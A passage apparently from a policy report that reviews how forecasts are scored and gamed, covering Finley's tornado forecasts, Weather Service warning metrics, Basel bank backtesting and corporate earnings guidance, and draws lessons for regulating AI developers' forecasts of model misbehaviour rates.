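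Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, analysed almost 13 million forecasts from 2008–10 and found that the channel's day-ahead probabilities were about 1.8 percentage points too high on average, down from 3.4 in the earlier study. The channel still avoided saying 50%, because it believed that viewers would take this as an admission of ignorance, although 50% was more than twice the average frequency of rain and so a strong forecast. The National Weather Service, which does not depend on advertisers, gave day-ahead probabilities that were two to three points too low. The study counted missing probabilities as zero, which may explain part of this shortfall.

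### Finley's tornadoes

Rare events create a different problem, which meteorologists first argued over in 1884 (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). From March to May that year, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes, then published the percentage of his forecasts that were correct.

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
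|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Within two months G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Finley's forecasts showed some skill. Of his 100 tornado forecasts, 28 coincided with a tornado, and fewer than two would have done so if he had scattered them at random. Gilbert proposed a measure that credits only successes beyond those expected by chance. He subtracted the chance hits from both the number of hits and the number of occasions on which a tornado was forecast, observed or both, then divided the first result by the second. Finley scores 0.216 on this measure, and the constant "no tornado" forecast scores zero. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share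 of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (28 of 51) and subtracted the share of occasions without a tornado on which Finley had raised a false alarm (72 of 2,752), which gave 0.523. A mathematician, M. H. Doolittle, got 0.142 by a third method.

Finley's real mistake was to give yes-or-no answers. Scored as probabilities of 100% and 0%, his forecasts have a Brier score of 0.034, nearly twice the 0.018 for always saying "no tornado" (lower is better). A tornado followed 28% of his "yes" forecasts and 0.9% of his "no" forecasts. If he had stated those two probabilities instead, his score would have been 0.0153, which is 14.2% better than stating the overall frequency of 1.8% every time. Doolittle's figure was also 14.2%. Finley couldn't have known the two frequencies in advance, but the calculation shows how much useful information his yes-or-no answers left out.

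A high success rate therefore means little when the event is rare, unless someone compares it with a baseline forecast. A developer that announced "no serious incident" before every release would also be right nearly every time. Forecasts of rare AI failures are even harder to score than Finley's tornado forecasts, because 51 tornadoes occurred during his three months of forecasting.

### The goals for tornado warnings

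The National Weather Service now has official goals for tornado warnings that avoid Finley's mistake, because correct forecasts of "no tornado" don't count toward them. The goals cover the share of tornadoes it detects, the share of warnings that are false alarms, and the lead time between warning and tornado. *Reevaluating Performance in the Statistical Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Schoor, Gibbs and Camp, 2018) traces these measures to the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993.

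Catching more tornadoes conflicts with issuing fewer false alarms. A forecaster issues a warning when the probability of a tornado passes some threshold. If a missed tornado does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold should be 10%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases the number of missed tornadoes, even if the forecaster's knowledge stays the same.

In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia (2018) sorted the tornadoes from 1986 to 2016 by when the warning came and found signs of such a shift in 2012.

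| Year | Warned before the tornado began | Warned only while it was under way | Never warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 1996 | 51% | 8% | 41% |
| 2006 | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 2013 | 53% | 12% | 35% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

In 2012 the default duration of a tornado warning became shorter, and Brooks and Correia also infer a greater emphasis on avoiding false alarms. False alarms became less common, but detection also fell, and the average lead time for tornadoes warned in advance dropped from 18.8 minutes in 1986–2011 to 15.6 in 2012–16.

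The evidence for a change in priorities is indirect, because Brooks and Correia inferred it from the warnings themselves, but it is fairly strong. Detection and false alarms fell together, as they would if forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing warnings. If forecasters had simply become worse at spotting tornadoes, false alarms should have risen as detection fell. The mix of tornado strengths was similar before and after 2012, and changes in it explain less than a tenth of the fall in detection. Most of that fall was among weak tornadoes, so it probably led to fewer deaths than one might expect from the table.

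The definitions of the measures also caused trouble. Until October 2007, the service counted a tornado as detected even if the warning came after it had touched down, so a service that never gave advance warning could have achieved perfect detection. The service also gave tornadoes without advance warning a lead time of zero and included them in the average. The official lead time therefore rose for years, although people who received advance warnings got them no earlier than before. An AI developer's resolution rule could have similar loopholes, for instance if it counted a misbehaviour as foreseen when the forecast came after the first user reports.

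### Judging forecasts only after disasters

People seldom look up old forecasts except after a disaster, when they want to know who predicted it. If the public judges forecasts only after disasters, a forecaster's best strategy is to predict disaster every time. Lerch and colleagues (2017) call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

Finley forecast a tornado on 28 of the 51 occasions when one occurred. Somebody who forecast a tornado on all 2,803 occasions would have caught all 51, and anyone who looked only at those 51 would never see the 2,752 false alarms. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score stops being proper once somebody uses the outcome to choose which forecasts to score. If the event happened on every occasion scored, the Brier score for a stated probability f is (f − 1)², and a forecaster gets a perfect zero by always stating 100%.

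A regulator can score every forecast, or only those for a dangerous season or a risky type of product, as long as it chooses them before anyone knows the results. When the National Hurricane Center reviews its forecasts of sudden strengthening in storms, it includes predictions of strengthening that never came, so false alarms count against it. If an AI regulator checked developers' forecasts only after a serious incident, it would reward the developer that had predicted incidents everywhere.

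### What holds forecasters to account

The National Hurricane Center is held accountable for its forecasts mostly through public records, and its forecasters face no penalty when a hurricane leaves the cone. Anyone can download the Center's individual forecast errors back to 1970, and each year its staff publish a report that compares the official forecasts with a baseline and with rival models.

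The baseline for storm track forecasts is a simple statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms, but no data on current atmospheric conditions. In 2025 the National Hurricane Center's official Atlantic forecasts had errors 52% smaller than this model's at 12 hours and 72% smaller at 48 hours. However, Cangialosi and colleagues report that a Google DeepMind model slightly outperformed the Center's forecasters in the Atlantic at 12 to 72 hours, in the first season that the Center used AI models in its daily work.

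The Center also has numerical goals under the 1993 Act, and it missed both of its Atlantic goals in 2025. Its average track error at 48 hours was 53.4 nautical miles against a goal of 52, and its average wind speed error was 13.7 knots against a goal of 10. Track errors were still below the five-year average at every range, and wind speeds were unusually hard to predict because many storms strengthened very quickly, so neither miss means that the forecasters had become worse. The baseline model's wind speed errors rose by as much as 90%, while the official errors rose by at most half. An automatic fine for missing the goals would have punished the Center for a difficult season, whereas a goal of improving on the baseline would have allowed for it. Cangialosi and colleagues reported both misses and explained the second.

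The Center determines the outcomes its own forecasts are scored against, an advantage a regulator should not give an AI developer. After each storm, its analysts draw up a "best track", a smoothed record of where the storm went and how strong it was, and score the forecasts against that. Satellite and aircraft observations leave them little room to adjust the track to suit a forecast, but a developer grading its own model's conversations would have much more room to adjust the results.

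Outsiders can hold a forecaster to account only if they have the forecasts. The Weather Channel didn't archive its own, so Bickel and Kim had to copy them from its website every day for 14 months before they could measure the wet bias.

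## Banks' own loss estimates and the capital penalty for misses

Since the late 1990s, regulators have let large banks make their own estimates of how much they might lose in a day's trading, then counted the days on which they lost more. A bank with too many such days has to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses. The Bank of England and the National Hurricane Center face no financial penalty when an outcome falls outside their published ranges. The bank rule is the closest established rule to the one proposed for AI developers, and economists have studied how banks responded to it.

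### Value at risk

A bank's value at risk is the loss it expects to exceed on only a small share of days. In the regulators' test that share is 1%, so a bank that reports a one-day value at risk of $10 million is stating a 99% probability that it will lose no more than $10 million the next day. This is a one-sided interval, so an unexpectedly large profit never counts as a miss.

The estimate comes from the bank's own model, which may track several thousand market prices and tens of thousands of positions. Staff choose how many years of price history to use, how volatile they expect each market to be and how closely they expect markets to move together. These choices can change the estimate substantially, and outsiders can't easily check them.

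A lower estimate immediately saves the bank money. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) explains that the original rules normally set the required capital at a multiplier, initially three, times the average value at risk over the previous 60 days. The rules used a ten-day value at risk, which banks usually calculated by multiplying the one-day figure by √10. A bank with a steady one-day figure of $10 million therefore needed 3 × $31.6 million, or about $95 million, in capital. For the banks in the study, the requirement averaged $1.7 billion in 2008, about half of what those banks paid out in dividends.

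### The 1996 rule

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of bank regulators whose standards national authorities turn into law, added a check on these estimates in its January 1996 *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”*. Every quarter, a bank counts the days in the last 250 trading days, about a year, when its loss exceeded its value at risk. An accurate 99% model should produce 2.5 of these misses on average. The number of misses puts the bank in a green, yellow or red zone and determines how much the supervisor adds to the multiplier.

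| Zone | Misses in 250 days | Addition to the multiplier of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | none |
| Yellow | 5 | 0.40 |
| Yellow | 6 | 0.50 |
| Yellow | 7 | 0.65 |
| Yellow | 8 | 0.75 |
| Yellow | 9 | 0.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 1.00 |

Five misses would raise the example bank's requirement from $95 million to $108 million, and ten would raise it to $126 million.

The Committee chose the additions to the multiplier to bring a bank's loss estimate back up to 99% coverage. Five misses in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98% of days. If daily results follow a bell curve, the estimate has to rise by about 14% to cover 99%, which means adding roughly 0.4 to the multiplier of three. Real trading losses are more extreme than a bell curve implies, and the Committee allowed for that too when it set the additions.

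In the yellow zone the supervisor can waive the addition, because an accurate model will sometimes miss five times or more and the Committee had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck". The bank must argue that its model is sound, and document and explain every miss. The supervisor's response depends on the cause. The addition should apply if an overseas office reported its positions wrongly, but the supervisor might waive it if markets suddenly became more volatile in a way that nearly every model would have failed to predict. Supervisors can also consider how far each loss exceeded the estimate, which isn't reflected in the number of misses.

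A bank in the red zone has much less room to argue. The supervisor should automatically add the full 1.00, investigate, and make the bank start improving its model immediately. The Committee allowed one possible exception, for a sudden market change that causes many misses for the same reason, but only in "the most extraordinary circumstances".

### What 250 days can reveal

The Committee chose three zones because no single threshold worked well. It published the chance of each number of misses for models of different accuracy, assuming misses are independent from day to day. Those figures give the following chances of landing in each zone.

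| True coverage of the "99%" model | Average misses in 250 days | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A bank with accurate loss estimates has about an 11% chance of five or more misses in a year, so a supervisor who always applied the capital addition would penalise it about one year in nine. It would almost never reach the red zone. A bank with 98% coverage, whose losses exceed its estimate twice as often as it states, would still be in the green zone 44% of the time and would reach the red zone only about 3% of the time.

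These error rates are high for a test with 250 outcomes a year, partly because the stated level is 99%. Even a bad model seldom misses at that level, so a year provides few misses to count. An AI developer will have far fewer than 250 outcomes, and a regulator would learn more from its 80% intervals than from its 99% ones.

### The rule today

The Basel Committee's current version, *MAR32 Internal models approach*, keeps the same zone boundaries but renames the yellow zone amber. The multiplier runs from 1.50 in the green zone to 2.00 in the red, so the maximum increase is still one third. It now applies to expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, though supervisors still count misses against value at risk.

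Some of the changes would be useful in a rule for AI. A bank now has to count misses in two ways, and the larger count decides its zone. One count uses its actual result. The other uses the result it would have had if it had held the previous evening's positions all day, which is what the model was forecasting. Using both counts deals with a problem that the Bank of England's conditional forecasts also had. A bank can't hide a bad forecast by making trades during the day that offset the loss, or dismiss a loss on new trades as outside the model's scope. An AI developer could likewise measure its misbehaviour rate both in the product people used and in the unaltered model that the forecast was about.

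If a bank can't produce a result or an estimate for a given day, that day counts as a miss. Banks must also leave fees and commissions out of both results. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson, in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, found that most banks tested their models on profits that included fees and revenue from trading during the day. Fees are fairly steady income, so including them makes large losses rarer and can conceal a faulty model.

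The rules also limit misses at each trading desk. A desk with more than 12 misses in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, has to calculate its capital with a standard formula set by regulators. These limits are loose, since an accurate model would average 2.5 misses a year at the 99% level and about six at the 97.5% level.

### Misses that cluster

A bank can have the right number of misses and still have a poor model if the misses come close together. Losses on consecutive days are more dangerous than the same losses spread over two years, because the bank has no time to rebuild its capital. Clustering is also a sign that the model adjusts too slowly when markets become more volatile.

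In 1998 the economist Peter Christoffersen published a test of whether misses occur at the stated rate (coverage) and whether they cluster (independence). It marks each day 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. It first compares the stated miss rate of 1% with the observed rate. It then compares a single miss rate for all days with two separate rates, one for days that follow a miss and one for all other days. If two rates fit the record much better than one, the misses are clustering. Each comparison produces a statistic equal to twice the difference in log-likelihood, and the two are added to test coverage and independence together.

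Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, applied the test to confidential daily records from six large US banks, mostly covering January 1998 to March 2000. One bank had three misses in 585 days, fewer than the six or so expected, and easily passed the test of coverage. But its clustering score was 7.11, and chance alone would produce a score above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The score is consistent with one of the three misses coming the day after another, which would make the miss rate one in three on days after a miss and two in 581 on other days.

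A second bank's results show a weakness in the test. The bank had six misses in 581 days, almost exactly the expected number. But five of them fell in the 64 trading days from August to October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed. The bank still passed the combined test at the usual 5% threshold. Christoffersen's test, as Berkowitz and O'Brien used it, checks only whether a miss makes another more likely the next day, so it can overlook misses a few days apart. Across all six banks, 14 of the 16 misses came in those three months.

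The banks' models also did no better than a simple statistical model that Berkowitz and O'Brien built as a baseline. It predicted each bank's results from its past profits and losses, without any information about the bank's current holdings. It missed on about 1% of days, as intended. Its loss estimates were lower on average than the banks' own, yet its misses were no larger in total. When markets became turbulent in August 1998, its estimates rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had misses, while the banks' own changed by between −20% and +30%. The banks' estimates adjusted slowly partly because regulation required them to be based on at least a year of market history.

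### Banks that overstated their risk

The six US banks should have had about 36 misses in total but had only 16. At four of them, the average value at risk was from 1.6 to more than three times the loss actually exceeded on 1% of days. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) collected 7,354 daily results from the annual reports of the six largest Canadian banks and found two misses, against an expected 74. They estimated that the banks had overstated their risk by 19% to 79%.

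The gap is too large to be luck, but not all of it was deliberate. Some banks estimated value at risk separately for currencies, interest rates and other businesses, then added the estimates, as if every business would have its worst day at once. US regulations required banks that combined separate estimates to add them this way. The US banks also left fee income out of their forecasts but included it in their results. Berkowitz and O'Brien found that subtracting each bank's average profit from its results brought the average miss rate close to 1%, although the three most cautious banks still had hardly any misses.

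Those three banks had less experience with such models, and Berkowitz and O'Brien suggest that banks with less confidence in their models leave more room for error. The test encourages this, since a bank's capital requirement can rise if it has more than four misses but never rises because it has too few. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on “How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?”*, also listed the supervisors' one-sided penalties among the causes of overstatement. Overstating possible losses keeps a bank safer but makes the published figure a poor guide to the risks the bank is taking. A regulator that penalised AI developers only for too many misses should expect the same result.

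### Understating risk when capital is short

Begley and colleagues looked for the opposite behaviour in the public filings of 16 large commercial banks from the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. An accurate 99% model should miss 0.63 times on average in a quarter of 63 trading days. The banks' average over 497 quarterly observations was close to that, at 0.54, but it varied widely by period, from 0.09 in 2002–06 to 1.52 in 2007–09 and 0.15 in 2010–13. The banks were too cautious in calm markets and missed far too often in the financial crisis, when regulators most needed reliable figures. UBS had 25 misses in one quarter.

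Much of this surge was due to the crisis itself, when nearly every model underestimated losses. To find out whether banks had also deliberately understated their risk, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more misses that quarter, equivalent to understating its value at risk by roughly 20%. Taking more risk when short of capital should not by itself cause extra misses, because the bank should report a higher value at risk and its miss rate should stay at 1%. The link with capital was stronger at banks with large trading businesses, which had more to gain from understating risk, and in the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

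An innocent explanation for some of this is that the banks with the worst models may have suffered the largest losses in the crisis, and so had both little capital and many misses. To rule this out, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. Banks heading for the yellow zone averaged 2.38 misses in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for those likely to stay green. They argue that a bank already in the yellow zone has less to lose from further misses, though its model should be about as good as that of a bank just below the line.

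That comparison is weaker evidence than the link with capital. It includes only 24 observations in the yellow group. Misses also cluster, so a bank with several recent misses would probably have more even if it reported honestly. But Begley and colleagues found that low capital had a larger effect on misses in the yellow group, which clustering alone doesn't explain as easily.

Evidence from lending supports their conclusion. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, studied loans that several banks make jointly. Each bank gives regulators its own estimate of each loan's risk. Banks with less capital reported lower risk on the same loans, so safer loans at some banks can't explain the gap.

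### Why the same rule encourages both

The multiplier alone does little to discourage understatement. Suppose daily results follow a bell curve and the supervisor always applies the addition. An honest bank would have an average multiplier of about 3.05, because it sometimes lands in the yellow zone by bad luck. A bank that reports 12% less than its true value at risk would have 98% coverage and an average multiplier of about 3.32. But that multiplier would apply to the lower figure, so the bank would hold about 4% less capital than the honest one. It would save capital because the Committee sized the additions to correct an understatement once there are enough misses to detect it, and often there are too few.

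A bank can save more capital by understating its risk further, because the multiplier stops at four. A bank that reported half its true value at risk would miss about 30 times a year and hold a third less capital than the honest bank. The main deterrents are therefore the supervisor's power to withdraw permission to use the model and the cost of the investigation that follows too many misses.

These costs also explain why a bank might overstate its risk. To raise its true coverage from 99% to 99.5%, a bank would have to report about 11% more value at risk and hold about 9% more capital. A bank with plenty of capital may accept that to avoid an investigation. A bank that is short of capital may instead understate its risk, because doing so lowers its capital requirement immediately, while the penalty comes later, if at all. By then the bank may have recovered or be able to raise money more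 cheaply.

The interval score avoids this problem by fixing the penalty for a wider interval relative to the penalty for a miss. The Basel rule also penalizes both, since a higher value at risk requires more capital and extra misses raise the multiplier. But the relative weight of the two penalties depends on how badly the bank needs capital that quarter, and the penalty for a miss doesn't depend on its size. In the autumn of 1998, one of the six US banks had a one-day loss about ten times its average estimate for those months, which counted as a single miss. An AI developer under pressure to release a model before a competitor would be in a similar position to a bank short of capital, because a reassuring forecast would help it now and any penalty would come after the release.

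### Relief when every bank misses

Markets became extremely volatile when the COVID-19 pandemic began in early 2020, and losses exceeded banks' estimates often enough to raise their multipliers. Many banks would soon have needed more capital at the same time because of a shock that none of them had caused. On 16 April the ECB (2020), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, temporarily reduced a separate multiplier that supervisors set, to offset the increase caused by misses. It wanted banks to keep trading so that markets would continue to function, and it promised to review the decision after six months.

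The relief was reasonable, because misses during a sudden shock to all markets are weak evidence of which banks have bad models. But it also lets a bank expect some leniency when others miss too, which weakens its reason to prepare for a shared shock. The current rules allow trading desks such leniency only in what the Basel Committee calls "the most extraordinary, systemic circumstances", and the desk has to update its model as quickly as practicable. A regulator of AI developers could reduce the need for improvised relief by comparing each developer's misses with those of its competitors, as Begley and colleagues did with banks.

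### Banks that stop using their own models

A bank can avoid the test by using the regulators' standard formula instead of its own model. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reported that Bank of Montreal and UBS both chose the standard formula under the new rules. The European Union granted temporary relief in June 2026, but according to *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026), it did little to encourage banks to use their own models. *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) found that risk managers expected further reforms to bring only a small increase in the use of banks' own models.

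The penalty for misses is probably not the main reason banks are giving up their own models. It has existed since the 1990s, when banks were keen to use those models, and the new rules add other demands, including a test of how closely each desk's risk model reproduces its recorded profits. Banks that stop using their own models must still hold capital under the standard formula, so they can't escape regulation by declining to forecast. No such formula exists for AI developers, so a regulator would have to create one or make the forecasts compulsory.

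## Company profit guidance and the law on missed forecasts

Companies listed on American stock exchanges often publish forecasts of their own profits, called guidance. A typical forecast is a range for the coming quarter, such as $0.97 to $1.03 a share. The forecasts are voluntary and no regulator counts the misses, but investors tend to sell the shares of a company that falls short, and some sue it. Managers have far more control over reported profit than a central bank has over inflation, because they run the business and prepare its accounts.

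The ranges have no stated confidence level. Hribar, Huseman and Melessa (2016), in *Implied Confidence in Management Range Forecasts*, point out that without one, a range's width doesn't necessarily show how uncertain the manager is. A manager may give a narrow range because they know a lot or because they accept a high chance of missing it. The researchers estimated the confidence implied by each range and found that it was higher at companies facing a greater risk of lawsuits. The threat of a penalty seems to make these forecasters more cautious, as it did at some banks.

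### Ranges set low enough to beat

Investors pay most attention to whether profit reaches the consensus, the average forecast of the analysts who follow the company. If it falls short, the share price can fall sharply, and managers can lose pay or their jobs. *Should Managers Provide Forecasts of Earnings* (Miller, 2009), a review of the research, describes a study in which managers who missed the market's expectations were slightly more likely to lose their jobs if they had also issued a forecast. Beating the consensus brings a reward, so managers gain from keeping it low.

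*Does the midpoint of range earnings forecasts represent managers' expectations* (Ciconte, Kirk and Tucker, 2013) compared 30,106 quarterly profit ranges forecast by US companies with the profits they later reported. If managers had wanted only to be accurate, profits should have fallen above and below their ranges about equally often.

| Where reported profit fell | 1996–2001 | 2002–2010 | 2010 alone |
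|---|---|---|---|
| Below the range | 15.4% | 13.1% | 5.1% |
| Lower half of the range | 23.2% | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| Exactly at the midpoint | 11.6% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| Upper half of the range | 28.5% | 23.7% | 22.0% |
| Above the range | 21.5% | 45.7% | 60.4% |
| Number of ranges | 5,300 | 24,806 | 2,135 |

The ranges contained 63% of outcomes in the earlier period and only 41% in the later one. Overconfidence could explain the low coverage. Bendavid, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, found that executives' 80% ranges for stock market returns, which they can't control, contained the outcome only 36% of the time. But overconfidence alone should produce misses on both sides, and from 2002 to 2010 more than three quarters of the misses were above the range. Ciconte and colleagues think the recovery from the financial crisis may have surprised managers in 2009 and 2010. The recovery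 can't explain the earlier years, including 2008, when 42% of outcomes were above the range and 17% below.

Suppose a manager expects a profit of $1.00 a share. An honest range might be $0.97 to $1.03, but the manager publishes $0.94 to $1.00. Analysts who take the midpoint expect $0.97, so a profit of $1.00 looks like a success. Ciconte and colleagues concluded that managers' real expectations were usually close to the top of the range. They link the change after 2001 partly to Regulation Fair Disclosure, a rule that stopped companies from guiding analysts in private.

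Managers could also have produced this pattern by inflating the profit they reported. To separate the two explanations, Ciconte and colleagues looked at 4,093 cases in which a company issued at least two ranges for the same quarter, on average about 110 and 45 days before it announced the result. Profit landed above the last range more often than above the first, even though managers knew more by the time of the last range and it should have been less biased. Inflated accounts can't explain the difference, because both ranges were for the same reported profit.

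Analysts hardly corrected for the bias and kept their own forecasts near the midpoint of the range. Investors corrected for it better, and share prices reacted as if the upper end were the manager's real forecast. Readers can learn to correct for a steady bias like this one, but then they can no longer take the published range literally.

Regulators and the business press had alleged that analysts started each year too optimistic and then "walked down" their forecasts to a level the company could beat. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2001) examined individual analysts' forecasts of annual profit from 1983 to 1998 and found strong support for the allegation in the years after 1992. Managers have also timed forecasts for personal gain. According to Miller's review, Aboody and Kasznik found that companies tended to publish forecasts of bad news just before granting managers stock options and to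 hold back good news until afterwards, which makes the options worth more.

### Adjusting the accounts

A manager can also reach a forecast by changing the reported profit. Profit includes sales that customers have not yet paid for, and it depends partly on estimates, such as how many of those customers will never pay. Accountants call the difference between profit and cash received "accruals". If a company with 100 million shares has forecast $1.00 a share and is heading for $0.97, it can make up the difference, ignoring tax, by cutting $3 million from its estimate of bills that will never be paid. To detect such adjustments, researchers use a company's sales and other business figures to predict its accruals, and treat any difference from the prediction as "abnormal".

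Kasznik (1999) used this approach on companies that forecast their annual profit. He expected managers to raise or lower reported profit to bring it closer to their forecast, and to do this more when a forecast error would expose them to greater harm from lawsuits and lost reputation. *Short-term earnings guidance and accrual-based earnings management* (Call, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reports that he found unusually high accruals at companies whose profit fell short of their own forecasts. These managers had apparently tried to reach the forecast and failed. The evidence is indirect, because a struggling company can also have high accruals when customers pay late or unsold goods pile up.

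Call and colleagues got a different result for quarterly forecasts. They matched companies that issued a quarterly forecast in the last 90 days of the quarter with similar companies that issued none. The forecasters had smaller abnormal accruals, and regular forecasters had smaller ones than occasional forecasters. Companies that gave only annual forecasts were no more likely than their matches to have large abnormal accruals. Both this result and Kasznik's can hold, because Kasznik's was about companies that fell short, while Call and colleagues measured the average forecaster.

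One reason they offer is that a manager who has already lowered expectations has less need to adjust the accounts. Research cited by Ciconte and colleagues fits this explanation. It found that in the early 2000s, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom made investors suspicious of reported profits, companies relied less on adjusting their accounts and more on managing expectations. Closer scrutiny of reported profits seems to have shifted the manipulation to forecasts.

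Some managers would change the business itself to hit a target. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, and 55% said they would avoid starting a very profitable project if it meant missing the analysts' consensus forecast for that quarter. Because the survey recorded stated intentions about analysts' forecasts, it doesn't show that companies' own forecasts cause them to pass up good projects. Miller's review describes one study in which companies that forecast regularly spent less on research and development, and another in which companies that stopped forecasting did not then invest more. The pressure to hit targets probably comes mostly from investors and would exist without guidance.

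### The 1995 safe harbour

Skinner (1995), in *Do the SEC's Safe Harbor Provisions Encourage Forward-Looking Disclosures*, concluded that fear of liability often prevented American managers from forecasting profits. Congress addressed this fear with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which created a "safe harbour" from private lawsuits for some statements about the future that prove wrong.

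Rosen (2007), in *The Statutory Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*, sets out three ways for a company to qualify:

- It identified the statement as forward-looking and included "meaningful cautionary language" with it.
- The statement was immaterial, meaning too unimportant to matter to investors.
- The people suing fail to prove that the company actually knew the statement was false.

Any one of these is enough, so an honest forecast is protected even without warnings. A careless forecast is also protected, because carelessness is not actual knowledge. Read literally, the first route even protects a forecast the company knew was wrong, if the warnings were good enough. None of the three depends on how often the company's past ranges contained the outcome.

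*Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) found that companies add cautionary language when their risk of being sued rises but don't remove it when the risk falls, so the warnings tend to accumulate. A long list of risks protects the company in court but gives investors no probability to check.

The safe harbour has many exclusions. The law firm Wiggin and Dana lists statements by people with certain recent convictions and statements made in connection with penny stocks, takeover offers and initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public. Owners gain from an optimistic forecast when a company goes public, and investors usually have little record to judge it by. The safe harbour would not protect forecasts an AI developer made in connection with its initial public offering.

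### Whether protection led to more forecasts

The Act offers a test of the objection that penalties make forecasters go silent. If they do, companies should have issued more forecasts once the Act reduced the penalty. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information*, studied 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies. After the Act, more of them forecast profits or sales, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger at companies with a higher risk of being sued, which makes it more likely that the Act caused it rather than, for example, the technology boom. Forecast errors didn't change significantly.

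Stanford Business School (1998) reported more detail from an earlier version of the study, which covered 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996. Most of the additional forecasts were good news about the distant future or bad news about the near future. Some companies also gave narrower ranges. The new forecasts were no more optimistic than the old ones, although critics of the Act had expected executives to exaggerate once they had legal protection.

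The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, had reached a less favourable conclusion in April 1997, that companies had not used the safe harbour to publish more or better forecasts. FindLaw's *Securities Litigation* gives two explanations, the lack of court rulings on how the safe harbour worked and a continuing fear of lawsuits under state law. Both findings could be right, because Johnson and colleagues studied industries that were especially exposed to such lawsuits. Their result is good evidence that liability deters the companies most at risk from publishing forecasts, but weaker evidence about companies in general.

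Even with legal protection, many companies didn't forecast. *Management Earnings Forecasts and Other Forward-Looking Statements* cites one study in which only 18% of profit announcements from 1995 to 2007 came with a forecast, and another in which only 29% of companies issued even one from 1994 to 2007.

Although liability for wrong forecasts discourages companies from forecasting, fear of being sued for hiding bad news can encourage it. In *To Warn or Not to Warn*, Kasznik and Lev (1995) studied companies about to report a profit far from what investors expected. Half said nothing beforehand, and fewer than 10% published a numerical forecast of profits or sales. But companies heading for a disappointment were more likely to disclose something, and the larger the disappointment, the more likely they were to give numbers. Miller's review cites evidence that such warnings reduce the chance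 and size of a payout when shareholders sue.

Companies also stop forecasting when their results are poor. In surveys cited by Call and colleagues, the share of companies giving quarterly guidance fell from 75% in 2003 to 27% in 2007. The finance chief of the clothing company Hanesbrands said the company gave no quarterly guidance because it didn't want to worry about being "a penny long or a penny short" each quarter. In a study described in Miller's review, Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal found that companies usually announced the end of their guidance after poor performance. Analysts' forecasts for those companies then became less accurate. Houston, Lev and Tucker found that companies that stopped giving guidance generally cut back on other disclosures too.

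### When an outsider measures the outcome

Auditors check a company's accounts, but managers still make many of the estimates in them. An AI developer would have less room to adjust a misbehaviour rate if an outside evaluator chose and graded the sample of conversations. The developer could still change the model to bring the rate into the forecast range, or bias the forecast itself. The change in companies' behaviour after Enron suggests that biased forecasts would become more common as the measurement became harder to influence.

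A developer might bias its forecast in either direction. Before release, it would benefit from a reassuringly low range, as would a bank short of capital. If the public paid more attention to the later result, the developer would do better with a high range that it could easily beat, much as companies issue profit guidance they expect to beat. A regulator can check for both biases by counting misses above and below the range separately. If the developer assigns equal probability to each side, a long record should show roughly as many misses above as below.

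Outside measurement is less useful when developers decline to forecast. It could make them more reluctant to do so, because they would run a greater risk of being proved wrong. The evidence from company guidance can't show how large that effect would be, since it comes from shareholder lawsuits, which may deter forecasters much more than a modest fine or a public record of misses. It also comes almost entirely from voluntary forecasts, and Call and colleagues warn that their findings don't apply to a rule requiring companies to give guidance. But if forecasting were voluntary, developers with bad results would probably be among the first to stop, and the remaining forecasts would make the industry look better than it was. An outside evaluator with access to the conversations could at least publish the misbehaviour rates of developers that had made no forecast.

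## How a forecaster can pass a test without knowing anything

Company managers who set their profit ranges too low know roughly what the profit will be, but a forecaster who knows nothing can also build up a good record if the tester only counts misses or checks calibration. Economists and mathematicians have worked out how far this cheating can go and which tests prevent it.

### Mixing useless intervals

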